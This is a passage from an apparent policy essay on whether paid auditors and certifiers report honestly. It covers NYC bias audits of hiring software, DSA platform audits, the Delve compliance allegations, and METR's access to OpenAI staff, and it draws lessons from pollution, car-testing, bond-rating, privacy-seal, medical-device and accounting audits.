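The 95% of employers with no posted audit did not necessarily break the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, might have decided that its use falls outside the law, or might have hidden the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a situation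 Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

The sample also came largely from employers that recruit Cornell University students, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The count does show that job seekers could find very few audits, which defeats much of the purpose of a law that relies on publicity.

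Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for audits of software covered by the law and then declined to post them. This can be rational, because a low impact ratio could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, and the lawsuit could cost more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year. Wright and colleagues also learned of one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8. They could not establish why, and the employer may have stopped using the software.

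A company that pays for an AI audit can often decide whether anyone sees it, so even an honest auditor may contribute to a misleading public record. Publishers could not hide their consent banners in this way, because a banner has to appear on the screen to work.

The published numbers give only limited support to the idea that auditors flattered their clients. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, published in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio fell below 0.8.

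Wright and colleagues had found only nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386, but the two results are compatible. Their 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one low ratio. This is only a rough check, because low ratios probably cluster in particular reports.

The law may have limited auditors' ability to favor their clients by requiring them to publish a ratio, which leaves less room for leniency than a written opinion. One auditor also declared whether each tool had "passed" its standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or clients with failing tools may have kept their reports private.

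Auditors also had repeat business to protect. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors to 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, almost all by the auditor that wrote the earlier report. Clients may have stayed because the work was good, but an auditor that expects to be rehired could lose that business by displeasing the client.

The DSA also requires platforms to commission and fund a yearly audit of their own compliance (Zornetta, 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*). The law includes safeguards that the consent market lacked: it prohibits conflicts of interest, requires technical expertise and restricts long relationships between an auditor and a platform. But EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* notes that the platform itself must take steps to verify its auditor's independence. A platform has little reason to check this thoroughly.

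### Can anyone tell good work from bad?

New York bias audits are harder for outsiders to check than consent banners, which a researcher can test by loading the website and clicking "Reject". Readers of an audit usually have only a table of results, without the software or the applicants' records.

Those tables can hide serious weaknesses. About 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues examined used "test data" instead of records of real applicants. The law permits this when there are too few records. One auditor used a random-number generator to score imaginary applicants. Such a test reveals almost nothing about the software, because random scores are, on average, the same for every group. Other employers posted audits of data pooled from several companies, and readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit.

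Missing information was even more common. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that all the missing applicants belonged to one group. If *s* is the number of people known to have been selected from that group, *n* is the number known to have applied and *x* is the number of missing applicants, the group's true selection rate lies between:

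*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

Suppose the software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a published impact ratio of 0.9. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. Suppose all 20 were women. If the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 120 = 37.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.08. The actual ratio could therefore be below 0.8 even though the published ratio is 0.9.

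In audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this worst-case assumption. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others. The lower figure is more realistic, although people who withhold their race may differ from those who state it.

Some problems were visible to anyone who read the audits' tables. Under the law's definition, no impact ratio can exceed 1, because every group is compared with the most selected one. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the basis for comparison.

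DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes how the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's regulator, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had checked 32 companies' posted audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential problems.

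The department had a workbook for these checks but did not use it, and did not consult the city's technology office. It relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has since agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The 17 problems were only potential problems, and some may have been minor faults in what employers posted rather than bad auditing. Still, this result is more discouraging than most from the consent market, because the department missed problems in documents it had already opened, whereas finding tracking after a user refused it took special software.

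### Who decides what counts as a pass?

The GDPR defines valid consent, although regulators disagree about details such as the colour of a button. AI auditors, by contrast, often have to turn a vague duty into testable criteria, and the client may decide many of those criteria.

The first DSA audits were published in late 2024. For *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) read most of the reports from 19 companies. Of eight social media platforms, the accounting firm EY audited five, including Facebook and YouTube. KPMG audited TikTok, Deloitte audited LinkedIn, and the consulting firm FTI audited X.

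EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would give no opinions on how to interpret the law. Where the DSA used an ambiguous word, EY cited the meaning Meta's management had chosen. For example, the DSA requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" way, and Facebook defined this as within 72 hours. An auditor who accepts that definition can check whether Facebook met its deadline without asking whether 72 hours is timely. Holznagel found no case in which EY told Facebook that its interpretation was inadequate.

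EY also drew no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations because the European Commission was investigating them and might find evidence that EY lacked. KPMG did the same for six of TikTok's. EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, so a lack of access does not explain the missing conclusions. The affected obligations include some of the most important, such as assessing the risks that a platform creates for society.

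A paid auditor can evidently criticize its client. FTI faced the same difficulty at X, where the Commission had opened a case about the company's risk assessments, but it still examined them and reported that it had seen no evidence that X had conducted them robustly.

Customer capture is one explanation for the softer reports. Another is that accounting firms are cautious by habit and don't want a regulator or court to contradict them. X may also have complied less than its rivals, which would give any auditor more to criticise. The reports alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and Holznagel's contrast includes only one strict audit.

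The omission most relevant to AI is that EY, KPMG and Deloitte all explicitly declined to give assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of platforms' algorithmic systems. EY's reason was that algorithms may not work consistently as intended, which is why someone would want them audited.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined how auditors tested whether YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok complied with rules on recommendations, children's data and advertising based on sensitive information. Auditors used different methods for the same rule and often lacked technical depth. They followed a general assurance standard whose techniques come from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and repeating a procedure. These techniques are better suited to a system for approving invoices, which should work the same way every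 day, than to a recommendation system, which responds differently to each user.

Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who trusted the platform's explanations would have missed this fault, which a researcher could find with a few test accounts. Solarova and colleagues recommend that auditors simulate users in this way, but warn that very rigid standards might not suit different platforms.

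New York's rules specified the statistic auditors had to calculate. But Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors could decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors can also use such discretion to make audits stricter. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practitioners who carried out New York audits, sets out criteria that cover a company's governance and risk assessment as well as the required statistics.

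A client that only wants to satisfy the law has no reason to pay for those extra checks. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor calls for rules under the White House Accord, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. The concern is reasonable if buyers cannot tell the two kinds of firm apart, though an auditor with high costs would be expected to want such rules anyway.

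IAB Europe's checklist for consent-management platforms left out the reject button, but anyone could read the checklist and object. When each auditor instead agrees on definitions with its client, readers have to compare hundreds of pages to discover that two favourable reports mean different things.

### What else does the auditor sell?

While a few CMPs had a stake in the data that consent made available, auditors are more likely to have a stake in consulting. An accounting firm that audits a platform may also hope to sell it tax advice or help with a new computer system, and an unfavorable report could put those sales at risk.

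New York's smaller firms faced similar incentives. Some also sold audit preparation, training or software, and two said this work was more lucrative than helping with the audits. Allowing some of it may be justified because a client with well-organised data is easier to audit properly, even though the firm then partly checks its own work.

Sellers' advertising again shows what they think buyers want. Grant Thornton's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit* offers "DSA assurance that makes each audit cycle easier". This is much milder than a CMP's promise to maximise opt-ins, and "easier" may just mean less paperwork. The page also warns platforms that the public will see any non-compliance.

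The evidence is thin. The DSA reports do not show that auditors with larger consulting practices were more lenient, and FTI, the strictest of the four auditors, is a consulting firm.

### Who takes the blame for a false report?

Publishers paid fines for faults in banners that CMP vendors had helped to design. New York's law places duties only on employers, so neither the auditor nor the maker of the hiring software faces a fine under it for a worthless audit.

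A dispute about the compliance start-up Delve shows how responsibility can be divided even further. Delve sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and certificates for ISO 27001, an international standard on information security. Delve had raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The allegations came from anonymous former customers. One of them, writing in *Delve* under the name DeepDelver, said their employer was among a few hundred clients that had received an email about a leaked spreadsheet of audit reports.

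IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the accusation that Delve fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without real testing. Corporate Compliance Insights adds that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports examined by the group making the accusation were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors. The group also alleged that draft reports contained conclusions and test procedures written in advance.

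Delve denies the allegations. It says it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates.

The allegations remain unproven, and the similar wording is weaker evidence than it seems, because hundreds of small software companies that rent the same cloud servers and follow the same template could honestly describe their security in nearly identical words. Writing conclusions before the tests would be much more serious, because nobody can know a test's results in advance, even with a template.

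The case concerns security compliance, but vendors sell AI compliance software in much the same way. The software gathers the evidence, an auditor signs the report, and the client shows the report to customers. In its reply, Delve places responsibility for the opinion on the auditor, much as CMP vendors place responsibility for consent on the publisher. IANS Research points out that if the certifications were flawed, the companies that relied on them might be liable.

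If a software vendor steers customers to particular auditors, those auditors can have more reason to please the vendor than any one customer. If an auditor has 500 customers who all pay the same fee, and 300 of them came through one vendor, losing one customer would cost the auditor 0.2% of its revenue, but losing the vendor's goodwill could cost it 60%.

The reaction to the allegations had no parallel in the consent market. Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* reports that technology firms began to distance themselves from Delve. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a less established source that treats the allegations as true, says that the start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve. Ad-tech firms could profit from false consent, but a business that relies on a false security report may suffer a breach. Some buyers of AI assurance will want strict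 assessments for the same reason.

### What if the assessor isn't paid but needs access?

METR takes no fees from developers, but it still needs them to provide models, records and people who will answer questions. Researchers can study consent banners without anyone's permission, and anyone can test a chatbot after its release, but only the developer can give access to an unreleased model or its training records.

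In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what staff may tell an evaluator. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

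The researchers disagree. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job and nobody had explained what he had done wrong. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The three said in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and he believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also said communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement at OpenAI.

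No public evidence shows which account is right. Employees can break a reasonable confidentiality rule while talking to an evaluator, and a company can use such a rule to punish someone for being too candid. Korbak is also describing his own dismissal, and Chan does not report that METR was the stated reason in the other two cases.

Neither account indicates that OpenAI suppressed METR's findings. METR had published a detailed report on the incident in late August, and OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors in November. The dispute is better evidence of the risk that employees will withhold information from evaluators, who depend partly on them to explain which records exist and which results look odd. If employees think a conversation could get them fired, they may say less, and the evaluator may never learn what it missed. This could happen even if OpenAI's decision was justified,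 because the remaining staff do not know exactly what OpenAI considered unacceptable.

### When does honest reporting pay?

An auditor with six clients paying equal fees loses 17% of its revenue when one leaves, while a CMP with 20,000 customers paying equal fees loses 0.005%. Six is a realistic number for an auditor that specialises in the most advanced models, since only six companies signed the White House Accord. New York's market was also small. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors there, which had produced an average of four reports each.

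The effect on honesty depends on what else the auditor stands to lose. Suppose it discovers a serious fault and has to choose between reporting it and overlooking it. If it cares only about money, it will report the fault when the expected cost of being caught exceeds the future income it would lose by offending the client:

*p* × *L* > *q* × *V*

Here *p* is the chance that someone exposes a false report, and *L* is what the auditor would then lose. *q* is how much an honest report raises the chance that the client leaves, and *V* is the profit the auditor expects from that client's future fees.

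Suppose an auditor has six clients, each paying $1 million a year. It earns $400,000 a year in profit from each and expects them to stay for five more years, so *V*, the expected future profit per client, is $2 million, ignoring interest. An honest report raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, for an expected loss of $1 million. If someone exposes a false report, the auditor loses $6 million, half of its expected future profit from all six clients, and pays $1 million in fines and damages. Honest reporting is therefore more profitable if the chance of exposure is more than 1 ÷ 7, or about 14%.

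These figures are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which matter most:

| Assumption changed | Expected loss from honesty | Loss if exposed | Break-even chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $7 million | 14% |
| An honest report is certain to lose the client | $2 million | $7 million | 29% |
| The client also buys $3 million of consulting a year, equally profitable | $4 million | $10 million | 40% |
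| Exposure drives no clients away | $1 million | $1 million | 100% |
| Fines and damages come to $20 million | $1 million | $26 million | 4% |
| The auditor has 60 equal clients | $1 million | $61 million | 1.6% |
| An honest report raises the risk of losing the client by only 10 points | $0.2 million | $7 million | 3% |

Consulting makes it much more expensive for an auditor to be honest, even though it also gives the auditor more to lose. The last row could describe a client whose own customers insist on a strict auditor, so it would lose sales by switching to a lenient one.

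Even a CMP with 20,000 customers wasn't extremely honest, though the row with 60 clients seems to suggest it should have been. This was partly because vendors seldom lost many customers when they were exposed. A CMP also had to choose one default for thousands of publishers, most of whom may have wanted the same thing. Suppose that being strict with everyone would drive away 20% of a firm's clients, while being exposed as lenient would drive away 50%. If fines are small, the firm does better by being strict only when the chance of exposure exceeds 20% ÷ 50%, or 40%, however many clients it has.

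Roughly the same reasoning applies to an unpaid evaluator if *V* is the value of future access. An evaluator that exists to study advanced models might value access to one developer's systems very highly. But it may also care more about the truth than the formula assumes, and so may many paid auditors.

Nobody has measured the chance that a false AI audit is detected. New York offers a crude indication, because the city's department found one problem where the Comptroller found at least 17. If a regulator caught one in 17 false reports, or 6%, the auditor in the first row would do better to overlook the fault. The real chance in New York was probably lower, since the department checked only 32 companies. The employer, not the auditor, would also have paid any fine.

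## What has kept auditors honest in other markets?

Auditors in other industries have been more truthful when their clients could not choose them and when someone repeated part of their work. The best evidence is an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The evidence from car testing, bond ratings, privacy seals, medical devices and company accounts is weaker but covers some remedies not tested in the experiment.

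### The Gujarat experiment

From 1996, Gujarat's High Court required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

The system had several formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the results. Plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees ($480), although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

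Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

| Change | How it worked | Why it might fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers picked the auditor, and the plant had to accept it | An auditor could still skip measurements if the fee did not cover them |
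| Fixed fee from a central pool | The auditor received 45,000 rupees whatever it reported | An auditor could pocket the extra money or pass some back to the plant |
| Back-checks | Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings | Plants could still reward lenient auditors by rehiring them |
| Pay for accuracy, in the second year only | The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 | Nobody can measure accuracy without back-checks |

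Under the old rules, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. For particulates, the soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 7% of plants were above the limit, but back-checks found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, audits overstated the share of readings within the limits by 29 percentage points. The new rules cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new rules. So the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms volunteering for the experiment.

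About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Water pollution fell the most, and air pollution showed no clear change. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, though the researchers give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

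Honest audits reduced pollution mainly at the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits barely rose. Those plants had reason to fear the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in more than 70% of cases where readings exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit.

### Which of the changes mattered?

The experiment can't fully answer this, because every plant under the new rules got all of the changes. Testing each change separately would have required many more plants.

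The pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the comparison group, just as they began to be paid for accuracy. The bonus probably helped, but anything else that changed at the start of that year could have contributed. Back-checks also seem to have had a separate effect. Auditors who had recently faced one became more accurate even at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those plants too.

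A simple calculation shows why back-checks could be such a strong deterrent. If an auditor invents the readings on ten visits, and each visit has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the chance of at least one back-check is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

One mismatch would not prove dishonesty, because pollution varies from day to day and the typical back-check took place ten days after the audit. The bonus scheme therefore averaged the differences between audit and back-check readings across several pollutants and many visits.

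These changes depended on three conditions. The colleges could repeat an auditor's measurements with the same methods, they never competed for the same audits, and the regulator could make plants accept an auditor they had not chosen. Even so, about three in ten plants filed no audit in a typical year, and the new rules did not significantly change that.

Research funds paid for the central pool, so the experiment did not test whether industry would agree to pay. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant, including the cost of cutting pollution, and produced benefits worth $7,300. They also warn that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors if the system lasted longer than two years.

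### When competition makes inspectors lenient

If clients can choose their inspector, giving them more inspectors to choose from may make inspections more lenient. New York State licenses private garages to test cars' exhaust emissions and fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by making the test easier to pass, and they earn far more from repairs and servicing than from testing. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

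*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined whether garages with more rivals passed more cars, using 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. The average pass rate was 93%, so a garage with one more rival passed roughly one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed.

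Busy areas might have higher pass rates for innocent reasons, such as better mechanics. But three other results point to leniency:

- Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- Competition raised pass rates for cars from 2000 or earlier but had almost no effect on newer ones. Stricter test rules made it harder to hide a fault on the newer cars by wiping the car's computer.
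- Competition had little effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to each nearby rival about four times as strongly as established ones.

Bennett and colleagues caution that they cannot prove causation, because garages choose where to open. The effect is also modest. They estimate that if no garage had a rival nearby, there would have been about 39,000 more failed tests, or about 2% of the roughly two million failures in the data. Garages without close rivals were surely sometimes lenient too, since drivers can travel further than 0.2 miles.

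The results support two remedies, limiting competition and making tests harder to manipulate. The evidence for the second is stronger, because the stricter rules for newer cars seem to have removed the effect of competition without closing any garages. This remedy requires a test that leaves the inspector little discretion, and mechanics still found ways to cheat, such as connecting the equipment to a different car. Ordinary policing was not enough. In 2010 the state audited every garage at least once and revoked 66 licences, about 0.6% of the total.

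Limiting competition has a poor record in other markets. Bennett and colleagues cite research showing that bond ratings rose when a third large agency entered the market, but having only a few dominant agencies had not guaranteed honest ratings before then.

### Does it matter who pays for a bond rating?

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Standard & Poor's used to charge investors to read its ratings, but in July 1974 it began charging the companies whose bonds it rated. Moody's had made the same change four years earlier.

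*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers, and the difference disappeared once S&P charged them too. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain the change.

S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered a bond's interest rate by 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only on bonds where its conflict of interest was greater, either because they probably brought in higher fees or because their issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

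*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), which studies the same period, challenges this interpretation. It found that after agencies started charging issuers, their default predictions became more accurate and timely relative to those of agencies paid by investors. It attributes this to contracts with issuers, which give agencies better access to private information. If so, S&P's higher ratings could have been better informed.

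Both explanations may be partly right, since an agency can learn more from its clients and still be too lenient with them. The link with higher fees looks more like a conflict of interest, though agencies may also investigate bigger clients more thoroughly. A reform that stops clients from paying may therefore have to guarantee access to information another way. The Gujarat auditors kept that access because the regulator ordered the plants to accept them.

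The conflict of interest looked much worse in the 2000s. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts that S&P and Moody's settled with the US government for contributing to the financial crisis by inflating ratings of mortgage-backed securities. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by issuers and one by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

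A milder remedy was a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies that required issuers to pay upfront, so that an agency would earn something even if the issuer disliked the rating. An agency loses less money this way when it gives a harsh rating, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency.

Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for high ratings but argues that ending the practice would not be enough to make ratings accurate. An agency with no reason to inflate ratings may still lack a strong incentive to work hard. Some investors may also welcome generous ratings because rules let them buy only highly rated bonds. Gujarat's reform addressed both the pressure to flatter and the weak incentive to work hard by removing the plant's influence and then paying auditors more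 for being right.

### TRUSTe and the sites that wanted a seal

TRUSTe sold privacy seals for websites to display. It began as a non-profit, became a for-profit company in 2008, and renamed itself TrustArc in 2017. As TrustArc, it was one of the five CMP vendors in the 2020 UK banner study.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked about half a million popular websites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically for spam, spyware and scams. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The results were embarrassing for TRUSTe:

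| Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 50 | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 13,148 | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 3 | 287 | 1.0% |

TRUSTe's certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. They were still more likely to be untrustworthy when Edelman controlled for site popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or asked for email addresses.

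Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which occurs when an offer attracts the buyers the seller should least want. Suppose a seal costs $5,000 a year. A respected shop might gain only $3,000 from it, because customers already trust the shop. A site that plans to sell its visitors' email addresses might gain $12,000 by looking respectable. If the certifier barely checks applicants, only the second business buys the seal.

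Now suppose the certifier keeps the fee but rejects three-quarters of dishonest applicants. The dishonest site can expect to gain only $3,000 (a quarter of $12,000), so it no longer applies. Customers then have more reason to trust the seal, so the honest shop may find it worth buying.

A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe relied heavily on applicants' self-assessments and charged up to $7,999 a year. It reported that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 had required a member to change anything.

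In theory, customers should learn to ignore a worthless seal, and companies should then stop buying it. But that may take years, particularly if the first members were reputable. TRUSTe had 28 certified sites in January 1998, and SiteAdvisor later rated none of them untrustworthy. By January 2006, TRUSTe had 1,554 certified sites, of which 3.4% were rated untrustworthy. Edelman had to apply recent ratings to the earlier years, so some sites may have been better or worse when they joined.

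After an earlier version of the study appeared, TRUSTe (2006) rejected its conclusion, saying that about 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. This doesn't rule out adverse selection, because dishonest sites may have been overrepresented among the applicants. A better defence is that the study used SiteAdvisor's test, which didn't measure compliance with TRUSTe's rules. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and fail the test without breaking those rules, though visitors who saw a "trust" seal probably didn't know that.

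The stricter BBBOnLine seal did better, with three bad sites out of 287, but that number is so small that the difference from uncertified sites could be due to chance. Its reviewers examined applicants in more detail, which created a backlog, and it had issued only 631 certificates when it closed to new applicants. Strict certification can therefore deter bad applicants and still fail as a business, especially if companies can get a well-known seal more easily elsewhere.

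In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual recertifications between 2006 and January 2013, while telling the public that it reviewed every certified company each year. It had also let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after 2008. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014), TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to pay $200,000.

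The payment came to less than $200 for each missed review, so it was a weak deterrent on its own. The final order, which the FTC approved in March 2015, gave the agency more leverage because each future violation could cost up to $16,000.

Official approval did not guarantee good checks either, so somebody needs to keep checking certifiers' work after they are approved. The FTC had authorised TRUSTe to run a scheme that let websites show they complied with children's privacy law. In 2017 New York's attorney general alleged that TRUSTe had failed to scan "most or all" of its 32 customers' websites for tracking on children's pages. TRUSTe agreed to settle, as Hunton (2017) reports.

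### What did the certifier of PIP's implants have to check?

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants before French authorities stopped their sale in 2010. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified PIP's implants. The EU's AI Act requires this type of assessor for some AI systems. Under the medical-device rules of the time, TÜV Rheinland had to review the implant's design documents and check that PIP had a sound quality system and followed it. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never tested an implant or examined the company's business records, which might have shown that PIP was not buying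 enough of the approved gel.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued the certifier TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held (case C-219/15) that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court accepted that certification was meant to protect patients, but left national law to decide when a patient could claim damages from the certifier.

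Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim that June because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had breached its duties. But in May 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case that many other women had joined. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it.

Liability can make a certifier more careful, but only if the law defines what careful work includes and victims can prove the certifier fell short. A duty to act on suspicious evidence is weak if the certifier has no duty to look for it. Compensation was also slow. The Paris ruling came 11 years after the implants left the market.

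The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation closed part of this gap. Notified bodies must now visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of the product. At that minimum rate, a fraud lasting two years would have about a 40% chance of coinciding with a visit. But too few notified bodies were ready to handle the work under the stricter rules, which was one reason the EU postponed its deadlines in 2023.

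### Inspecting the auditors of company accounts

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, let US public companies go on hiring and paying their own auditors but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee those auditors. The PCAOB decides which firms may audit public companies and can fine them. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. The Act also restricts what else auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

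Some countries did not let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, used this difference to compare the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors that the PCAOB could inspect were more likely than the others to warn that a client might go out of business, and they reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The countries that refused access may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would provide.

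Inspection may also have driven out poor auditors. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that they had done worse work than the small firms that stayed. Some good firms may have left too, because inspection is a greater financial burden for a firm with few clients.

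Inspectors were still finding serious problems two decades later. In 2023 they judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed. The rate for all audits is probably lower, since inspectors choose many audits that look risky. But the figure shows that regular inspection did not make thorough work routine.

PCAOB inspectors mainly review the auditor's files, whereas the colleges in Gujarat went back to the factory and measured the pollution again. An auditor that knows an inspector is coming can improve its file after the audit. Staff at KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, did this after former PCAOB employees helped them obtain confidential lists of the audits due for inspection. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

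## How could AI certification and audit be designed to stay honest?

AI companies can already buy several kinds of certificate, but most prove less than a customer might assume. Even an honest audit of a company's procedures can mislead customers about its products. A good scheme therefore has to make clear what its certificate means and stop assessors from certifying companies that don't deserve it.

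### What do existing certificates attest?

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers a company's "AI management system", meaning the policies and procedures it uses to govern its AI. ISO and the IEC publish it for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. SAI Assurance's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Information Technology Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* explains that the standard does not cover the details of particular AI applications. A company could follow a proper procedure for reviewing its hiring software, decide to accept a high risk of bias, and keep its certificate. According to the compliance website Nexurion, the certificate lasts three years, with annual checks, and does not prove that a model is safe.

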